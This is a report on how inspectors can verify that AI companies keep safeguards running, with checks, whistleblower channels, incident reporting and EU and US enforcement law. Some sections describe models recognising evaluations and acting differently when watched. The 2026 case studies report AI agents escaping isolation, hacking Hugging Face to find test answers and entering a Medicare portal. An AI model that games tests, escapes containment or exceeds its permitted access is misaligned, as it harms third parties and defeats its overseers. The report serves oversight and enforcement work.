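Proving a company's intention can be slow and expensive. Claimants in a huge English case against several car makers alleged 40 illegal devices, but claimed that only about seven detected the test, as Volkswagen's had (High Court, 2026). In July 2026 the judge ruled that a device was illegal only if its purpose was to make the emission controls work differently when it detected the test (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). She found such devices in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles but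 in none of the sampled Fords, Renaults or Nissans (Mondaq, *Dieselgate England*, 2026). The experts' reports alone ran to 10,000 pages, and appeals are likely.

For the weapons filter, a legislator can avoid much of this difficulty by making any unfiltered route a violation, whatever the reason. The company's intention would then affect only the size of the penalty.

AI services are also harder to inspect than cars. Regulators could still examine Volkswagens that had been on the road for years, but the example company can change its service for a single customer within seconds, and nobody can test an old version once the company deletes it. The law should therefore require the company to keep a copy of every version it has served, along with the settings.

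### When the model itself recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised emissions tests. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often resemble each other more than they resemble customers' requests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 conversations and tasks drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 83% figure may understate the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they did before.

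*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. Models took fewer covert forbidden actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. A good test result could therefore overstate how well a model behaves with customers.

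Inspectors can look in a model's written chain of thought for signs that it has recognised a test. Ansari points out that some providers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, and that current evidence does not establish that the chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

A model can behave differently in a test and in use, even with the same weights. This is a bigger problem for the example company's refusal training than for its filter, which has the simpler job of sorting text into dangerous and harmless. So inspectors need proof that the company still runs the audited weights, and also evidence from real traffic or from tests that closely resemble it.

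### Six checks on a running system

The checks below cover different ways a system can change. In the last column, the readiness ratings for attestation and request logs come from Ansari, and the judgement about monitoring a whole company comes from Brundage and colleagues. The other entries reflect how common the necessary tools are.

| Check | What a good result proves | What the inspector must trust | Cost to the example company | Readiness in 2026 |
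|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the audited version | The files are identical to the audited ones | That customers' requests go to those files | Minutes of computing per release | Usable now |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular machine runs the audited program and model | The chip maker, and that no other machines serve customers | Engineering work and a slightly slower service | Near-term |
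| Signed logs | Nobody has changed the entries since signing | That the entries were true and complete | Mainly storage | Logs usable now; independent proof of what they record needs more work |
| Unannounced requests | Bypasses are rare on the routes tested | That the company can't recognise the inspector | A few hundred requests per route | Usable now |
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing has changed enough to trigger an alarm | The monitoring program and its data | Staff time to investigate alarms | Usable now on known routes; not yet feasible for a whole company |
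| Expiring findings | The old result still applies to the current version | That every relevant change comes to light | Repeated tests | Usable now |

### Fingerprinting the audited version

At the end of the audit, the auditor hashes the program, the settings, the filter and the main model. An inspector can later hash the files in use and compare the results with the auditor's. The main model takes up 200 gigabytes, so hashing it takes a little over three minutes on a server that processes one gigabyte a second. A different hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters.

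The fingerprint has to include the settings, because otherwise someone could switch off the filter without changing any of the hashes. The company shouldn't be the only one to compute the hashes, since it could hash the audited files while using different files to serve customers. An inspector could choose a server at random and watch it compute the hashes, but would still have to confirm that the server handles real requests.

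The inspector can also check from outside by sending the same questions to the live service and to a stored copy of the audited model, then testing whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as compressing the weights to save memory, so it justifies questioning the company but doesn't prove a violation. The method is also poor at detecting small changes and can't check routes the inspector can't reach.

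### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation lets an inspector check what a chip is running. The inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip hashes the program and model loaded into its protected area, and signs the hash and the random number with a secret key from the manufacturer. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited version. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old signature.

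Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support this kind of protection, and Google rents out protected machines. But Ansari found that none of the four providers in his study offered the protection for the models they sell access to. He rates it as near-term, roughly two to three years away, and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

The effect on speed appears small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models. But the tests used one chip. The example company's model needs at least three, and moving data between protected chips can add further delay. The company would also have to pay engineers to adapt its service.

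A valid attestation covers only the machine that produced it. If the company attests 95 servers and runs five more without a filter, the inspector can receive 95 valid attestations and not learn about the other five. Customers could program their systems to refuse any server without a valid attestation, but a customer who wants unfiltered answers has no reason to do so. The inspector therefore also needs a complete list of the company's machines. The purchase and power records used to find large developers can help check that list.

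Researchers are working on stronger proofs. One would attach a certificate to each answer, linking it to the request, the weights and the protected machine. Another, a zero-knowledge proof, would show mathematically, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in the chip, that a particular model produced the answer. Ansari estimates that both need perhaps five to ten years of research. Producing zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models currently takes far too much computation for commercial use.

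Protected hardware can also have flaws. Ansari argues in his hardware study that inspection equipment need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, and he compares this with the standard for nuclear inspections. This standard is reasonable for a company under ordinary domestic law, because the company would risk heavy penalties if an inspector found a damaged seal. It is less reassuring against a government that expects no consequences for tampering.

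### Signed logs

The company can protect the filter's logs the same way as its code history, by linking the entries with hashes and sending the regulator the latest hash every day. This would expose any later change to those entries. But a faulty or rigged program could still write "checked" without checking anything. Running the logging program on attested hardware would make that harder.

Companies often don't keep logs long enough for an annual audit. Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. With 30 days of logs, an annual auditor would see records from about 8% of the year.

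To protect customers' privacy, the company could keep a longer record of the filter's decisions that leaves out the text of the conversations. At 10 million requests a day and 200 bytes per entry, this record would take up about 730 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The auditor could use it to see when and on which routes the filter was running, but would need separate tests to find out whether its decisions were right.

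### Unannounced requests from ordinary accounts

An inspector can open ordinary customer accounts and send requests without telling the company. If a random 2% of requests bypass the filter, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 149 test requests will do so, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049.

But the inspector might not notice the bypass, because the model may refuse the request on its own. If it refuses nine out of ten such requests, only 0.2% of the inspector's requests would get a dangerous answer, and the inspector would need 1,497 of them for the same chance of detecting the bypass. With signed logs, 149 requests are enough. The inspector sends them, waits until the company has submitted that day's hash, and only then asks for the matching log entries. A missing entry reveals a bypass even if the model refused. The requests can also be harmless, which avoids drawing attention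 to the account.

The inspector should send requests at random times. A filter that is off for 2% of the day is off for about 29 minutes, so 149 requests sent in one afternoon could easily miss that period. The requests should also come from several accounts representing different types of customer, since a company that recognised the inspector's account could treat it differently. A regulator may need explicit legal permission to open accounts under a cover identity, because doing so could break the company's terms of service.

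Ordinary requests never take a route reserved for certain customers or staff, so an inspector cannot find such a route by sending more of them. The inspector has to compare the company's list of routes with contracts, invoices and network settings, or speak to the people who use the route. The single entry point that would make the code easier to inspect would also help, because a reserved route would have to appear in its settings.

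### Continuous automated monitoring

A monitoring program can check the fingerprints and settings every hour and count how many requests the filter blocks. Suppose one route carries 100,000 requests a day and the filter normally blocks about 100 of them. The daily count would usually vary between 80 and 120 by chance, so someone should investigate if it suddenly fell to 10. But if 2% of the traffic bypassed the filter, the average would fall only from 100 to 98, which is too small a change to notice amid the normal variation.

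Regular test requests can find these smaller gaps. If the company sent five a day on each of its five routes, it would send about 9,100 a year. If the filter stopped working entirely on one route, the next test on that route would reveal it. If 2% of requests on one route bypassed the filter at random, the tests would have a 95% chance of detecting the problem within about 30 days.

Monitoring helps only if someone responds to the alarms. If 1% of the 25 daily tests failed for harmless reasons, such as a lost connection, staff would get a false alarm about every four days. Repeating a failed test would remove many of these false alarms, but the monitor should still record the first result, because a real gap in the safeguard may also be intermittent.

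Companies may object that a live connection to a regulator could expose trade secrets or give attackers a way in. To limit these risks, the monitoring program could run on the company's premises and send out only alarms, hashes and daily totals. Brundage and colleagues would leave slower-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, to periodic audits, and add extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases. This is sensible because a program that detects changed settings would not detect a manager discouraging staff from reporting them.

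### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. The approval scheme in *Certified Safe* similarly sets conditions for using a model and requires safety measures to continue after its release.

It makes sense for a change to cancel only the audit findings it affects. If every release cancelled the whole audit, the example company would need a new one every nine days.

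| Change | Finding that expires | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| New filter weights or a new threshold | The filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests | Repeat the 299 tests with fresh questions |
| New product or customer route | The filter covers every route | Add the route to the list and test it |
| New main model | The model refuses dangerous requests without the filter | Repeat the refusal tests, and check the filter on the new model's answers |
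| New logging program | The logs are complete | Send test requests and find them in the log |

Even if every release changed the filter, the company would need only 11,960 filter tests a year, most of which it could automate. The auditor would still have to check some of the results.

Kwon and Casper point out that European rules require a new assessment when a model's capabilities change significantly, but let the company decide which changes are significant. Fingerprinting the relevant files would remove that discretion, because any change to them would trigger a test.

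Under strict expiry, a company that finds a hole in its filter might delay the repair to keep its audit valid. The rule should let it release urgent repairs immediately and complete the tests within a few days, with the old finding marked as suspended in the meantime.

### Models used only inside the company

Most of these checks work worst on systems that are only used internally. Kwon and Casper explain that a public product attracts user reports, outside research and press coverage, while an internal system attracts none of these. Employees can also keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other tools without a release date that would trigger a review. An internal model may be able to read private code, start training runs or change other systems, which a public chatbot usually can't do.

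In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the rules on internal use. The European AI Act exempts research and development before a product's release but covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and the boundary between the two is unclear. The Californian and New York laws explicitly address internal use and require quarterly summaries, but neither provides a way to verify them independently. A proposed federal law would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. *Certified Safe* had already listed unsanctioned use, for instance inside the company, first among the challenges to its approval scheme.

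The law should not require the weapons filter on every internal version, because red teams need to see how the model behaves without it and researchers need unfiltered versions to develop better safeguards. It could allow exceptions if the company registers each unfiltered version with its fingerprint, purpose and permitted users, and logs every use. At the example company, ten safety researchers might have access to an unfiltered version for three months, while the sales team would have to use the filtered product.

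An inspector could check the register against the access controls on the company's servers and the chip-hours used for internal work. If the registered versions account for only 60% of those hours, the company should explain the rest. But a few employees using an unregistered model would take up too little computing power to stand out, and the inspector would probably learn of it only if one of them reported it.

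## What insiders and incidents reveal

Suppose a sales manager at the example company gives an important customer a copy of the model without the weapons filter, and nobody enters the copy in the register. The auditor has no record of it, so never tests it. But the manager, the engineer who set it up and perhaps a few colleagues know about it. An inspector could learn of it from one of them, or after someone has misused it.

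*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates protected channels for insiders as technically ready, while AI systems that would audit developers automatically lack even working prototypes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering are likely to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. Both papers are about halting dangerous AI development, but an ordinary safety inspector has the same reason to want informants. An insider can point out a gap in the filter that the inspector would otherwise have to search the whole company to find.

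### How a whistleblower channel works

A law that sets up a channel for insiders to report safeguard violations must specify who may report, to whom, what protection they get and whether they receive a reward. It should cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, since a contractor may run the servers. People should be able to go straight to the regulator, because the manager who receives an internal complaint may be the one who removed the safeguard. A two-way anonymous mailbox lets the inspector ask follow-up questions without learning the person's name.

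Suppose the engineer reports that one customer has had an unfiltered copy since 3 March. The inspector can check this against the customer's contract, the server settings and the logs for that date, without sampling. But if the inspector asked only for that customer's records, the company would learn what the informant had revealed, and perhaps only three people knew it. The inspector could ask for the same records on the 40 largest customers instead.

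### What the American securities regulator pays

The best-documented precedent is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. People who voluntarily provide original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive 10–30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the SEC awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people from 2011 to the 2024 fiscal year. In the 2025 fiscal year it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, down from $255 million to 47 the year before.

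Rewards like these can't replace protection against dismissal, because the engineer can't count on getting one. If an AI regulator with the same rules collected €10 million from the example company, he would get €1–3 million. But if he thinks his report has a one-in-ten chance of leading to such a penalty, the reward is worth €100,000–300,000 to him on average, which may be less than he would lose if the company fired him and no other AI company hired him. One SEC whistleblower in 2025 saved investigators significant time and got nothing, because the SEC had collected no money by the time of its final order.

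They would also do little to expose violations by small developers. A €50,000 fine on the three-person firm that adapts an open model would be far below the SEC's minimum. Even without a minimum, an award of 10% of the fine would be €5,000, which is hardly enough to persuade someone to report one of their two colleagues.

The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. In 2025, it did so eight times for delay and four times for involvement. Reducing awards is better than refusing them, because the people who know most about a missing safeguard often helped remove it.

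Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, of which some 12,000 came from two people. Reading the other 15,000 at an hour each would occupy about nine people for a year. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people that year. An AI regulator would probably get far fewer tips, but it would still have to check each one rather than treat it as proof.

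It is harder to say how much misconduct the programme exposes that investigators would otherwise have missed. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments* cites a 2024 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, which found that monetary awards encourage people to report. It also quotes advocates who fear the recent fall in payments will discourage reporting. These advocates campaign for whistleblowers, and one year's figures can't confirm their prediction.

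### Protection for people who work on AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the act provides no financial rewards for whistleblowers.

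These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer who sets up copies of the model for the sales team. The act also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example company used 12% of that, so its staff would have to rely on general employment law.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. People may report directly to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, so the three-person firm would not need one. The directive does not require governments to pay rewards.

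Little public evidence shows how often AI workers use these protections, though California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymised figures in 2027. In an earlier case, reported by The Washington Post in July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, which they said could penalise employees for taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

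An employee who has signed such an agreement may not know that they can still legally report to the regulator. A regulator could require companies to state this in every contract and severance agreement, which would cost almost nothing.

### Fewer witnesses

Suppose k people know about the missing filter and each has a probability r of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

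1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 5% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 20 people and 14% with three. A large company therefore has more trouble keeping a secret than a small one, unless it limits the secret to a small team. In practice people influence each other. If the company fires the first person who complains, the other 19 may stay silent.

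Automation lowers the chance of a report, just as a smaller team does. If AI systems took over the work of 17 of those 20 people, the chance would fall from 64% to 14%. *Verifying Restrictions* predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement enters into force. But it also notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. An inspector could require the company to keep the systems' instructions and records of their actions, and could then search them for work on an unfiltered copy. These records would partly replace the missing witnesses if the company couldn't alter them.

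*Verifying Restrictions* also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is following the rules. The proposal is modeled on a 2002 American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. At the example company, the five employees could certify that every route to the model has the filter. The paper describes such statements as cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. They are more useful against carelessness, because people who might be punished for a false statement have a reason to check the routes before they sign.

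### What to report after an incident

If no insider reports a missing safeguard, the inspector may first learn of it from an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report deaths, serious injuries, cybersecurity incidents and other concrete harms, along with near misses. Developers would also describe cases in which their own safety procedures failed or were not followed. Governments and independent experts would receive this information, as would other developers, but only if they contributed their own.

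A useful report on the weapons filter would give the time, the route, the filter's version and decision, who noticed the problem and how long it lasted. The inspector can often use these details to work out which part of the safeguard failed.

| What the records contain | Likely fault | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The filter examined the request and let it through | It did not recognise the danger | New tests with similar requests |
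| No entry for the request | The request bypassed the filter, or the logging failed | The settings for that route |
| The filter blocked the request, but the customer got an answer | The program ignored the filter's decision | The code that handles blocked requests |
| An alarm, then hours without action | Staff did not respond | Instructions and interviews with the people on duty |

A single incident shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. The number of reports is a poor measure of that rate, because a company that looks hard for failures will report more of them than one that doesn't look. If the example company reported no incidents for a year, the inspector should ask how it would have noticed one.

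California's act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A company could delay "discovery" by not investigating an alarm, so the reporting period should start when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident.

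Definitions can also leave gaps. Under the Californian act, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though some kinds of deception by a model also count. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The best-known incident of 2026 involved such a model.

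### Four cases from 2026

In each of these cases, a company's AI system reached outside computers or services that it was not supposed to reach.

| Case | Date of event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who brought it to light | Safeguard that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face before 16 July; OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | Isolation from the internet; monitoring of research models |
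| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Correctly configured tests |
| OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the government | OpenAI | Limits on the sites a research model can enter |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | OpenAI | Automatic shutdown |

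The attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating them from the internet. The models, which could use software tools, got out through an internal service for installing software and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

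OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report it published the same day. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had broken down, security staff found that someone had tampered with it. They repaired it and resumed testing two days later, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was.

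The monitoring tool had therefore worked on 27 June, and the failure was in the response. OpenAI also monitored its models' chains of thought, but it had concentrated on models that employees used for coding, and this monitoring did not cover the tests. An inspector who asked only whether OpenAI had such monitoring would have got a truthful "yes". A weapons filter that covers the website but not the business interface has the same gap.

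OpenAI disclosed its role one day after connecting its agents to the attack, which would meet any of the deadlines above. But a rule that covered near misses could have required a report in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It built this system knowing what had happened, so the estimate may be too favourable. Under the new procedure, staff should pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

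The incident on 20 September tested these improvements. California has since sued OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's account. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its isolated environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, detection had improved greatly since July, but the response still took four times as long as the 30-minute standard. OpenAI disclosed the incident by 25 September, as the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

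The Medicare case took much longer to emerge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister said this happened on 18 June. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, and said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

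Documents released in November show that this delay had two parts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noted the access internally by 12 August, so the company took up to 55 days to discover the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time to discovery, while a 15-day reporting deadline would have roughly halved the time from discovery to report.

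Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports evidence from a parliamentary hearing in October that the Australian government might not have discovered the access without OpenAI's email. Victims therefore can't depend on their own security to detect access that a developer doesn't report. The article also reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity and admitted that its first responses "fell short".

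Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. The earliest incident therefore stayed out of public view for three to four months. If the configuration already allowed access, the models did not need to defeat a safeguard, so checking the settings before each test might have prevented the breaches.

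### How independent are the accounts?

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies that had the failures. The Hugging Face attack is the best documented because the victim also investigated. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. An inspector could compare that reconstruction with OpenAI's.

OpenAI also let in three outside reviewers, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That period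 excludes the sighting in May and the decision in June to let the test continue, so the explanation for the missed warnings rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR later said that a thorough investigation should let investigators run the models involved, read complete records of what the models did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests a quicker, narrower inquiry first to establish the basic facts. For the example company's filter, investigators could do much of this in days, because they would mainly need the logs, the settings and the staff on duty.

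### Estimating the failures nobody has found

The four cases show that failures at large, well-known companies can go unreported for weeks or months. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they include only failures that someone found and disclosed. The failures also arose in testing, training and research, so they reveal little about how often filters fail for ordinary customers.

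California's lawsuit suggests that the public sees only some of the failures that companies know about. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right, at most about a third were public. Many of the others may have been minor, since losing control of an agent doesn't mean that it successfully attacked anyone. Neither figure includes incidents that OpenAI failed to notice.

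An inspector can sometimes estimate the number of unnoticed failures by comparing two lists, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the example company finds 20 gaps in its filter in a year, outside researchers find 10, and 5 of these are gaps that both found. The company found half of the researchers' 10, so it probably finds about half of all gaps, which puts the total at about 40. The two lists together contain 25 different gaps, which leaves about 15 that nobody has found.

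Comparing a company's list of gaps with one from outside researchers gives a reliable estimate of the total only if the two groups search independently and every gap is equally easy to find. Obvious gaps tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The method also fails for systems that only employees can use, because outside researchers cannot compile a list. For those systems, the inspector would need to compare the company's list with confidential reports from staff.

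## Legal powers and penalties

Once an inspector has proved that the example company serves some customers without its filter, officials may be able to demand more evidence, order a repair, take the product off the market or impose a fine, depending on the law. By December 2026, the European Union had all of these powers over developers of general-purpose models. Three American states had passed laws that rely mostly on companies' own published plans and on penalties for breaking them. No fine under any of these laws has become public.

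### The European Union

The AI Act covers developers who offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. The example company's training run exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that its model poses a systemic risk and places stricter duties on the company. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of such models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties.

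The Act requires the company to reduce the risk of misuse but does not mention a weapons filter. The company can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. An enforcer who wanted to penalise the company for not having a filter would therefore have to argue that its other measures were not enough. That would be easier to argue if the company had promised the filter in its own safety plan.

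The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can require a company to provide documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

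These powers would let an inspector do much of the work on code and testing needed to enforce the filter duty. But they concern the model, so a company might dispute whether they cover surrounding software, such as a staff tool. These articles also do not expressly allow officials to search a company's offices.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For the example company, the maximum is €30 million. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists separate grounds for a fine, including giving misleading information, ignoring a corrective measure and refusing access for an evaluation, so a company could be fined for refusing access even if its filter works well.

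The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Arab48 reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and notes that a request does not imply a violation.

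After the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies, which have a legal duty to report incidents, had reported some, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

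The Act's reach is also uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed that it applies to these incidents. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, while the models involved were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court may have to decide. If the official is wrong, the Commission could do little about an unfiltered model that the example company used only for research.

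Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the European Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (*California SB 53*, 2025, Emerging Technology Observatory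 copy). The developer must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of any material change, according to the National Law Review.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), SB 53 allows penalties for not publishing a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident or not following the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for one. The law itself gives officials no specific power to read code or test a model.

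A Californian developer that left out a weapons filter would therefore break this law only if its framework had promised one. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the duty to Fortune as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. In February 2026, his group made the first public allegation of a breach, in a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. No penalty has become public.

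New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

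Unlike California, New York has a dedicated supervisor. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with authority to write further rules. Large developers must file disclosures with the state, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. If that is right, not filing for a year would cost a developer $365,000, which is little for a company above the revenue threshold.

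Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these state laws to require outside audits. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

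Skipping the audit is a violation, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The missing report would make it easy to detect. The maximum penalties match New York's. If a thorough audit costs $1 million or more, as Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second assurance level, a developer might save about as much by skipping its first audit as it would pay in penalties. The maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is a stronger reason to comply.

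| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | What officials can demand | Maximum penalty | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Information, access to the model and source code, corrective measures | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests |
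| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million revenue | A published safety framework that the developer follows, incident reports | Required documents and reports | $1 million per violation | One public allegation, no known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million revenue | Similar to California, plus filings with a state office | Filings and reports, with more rules possible | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
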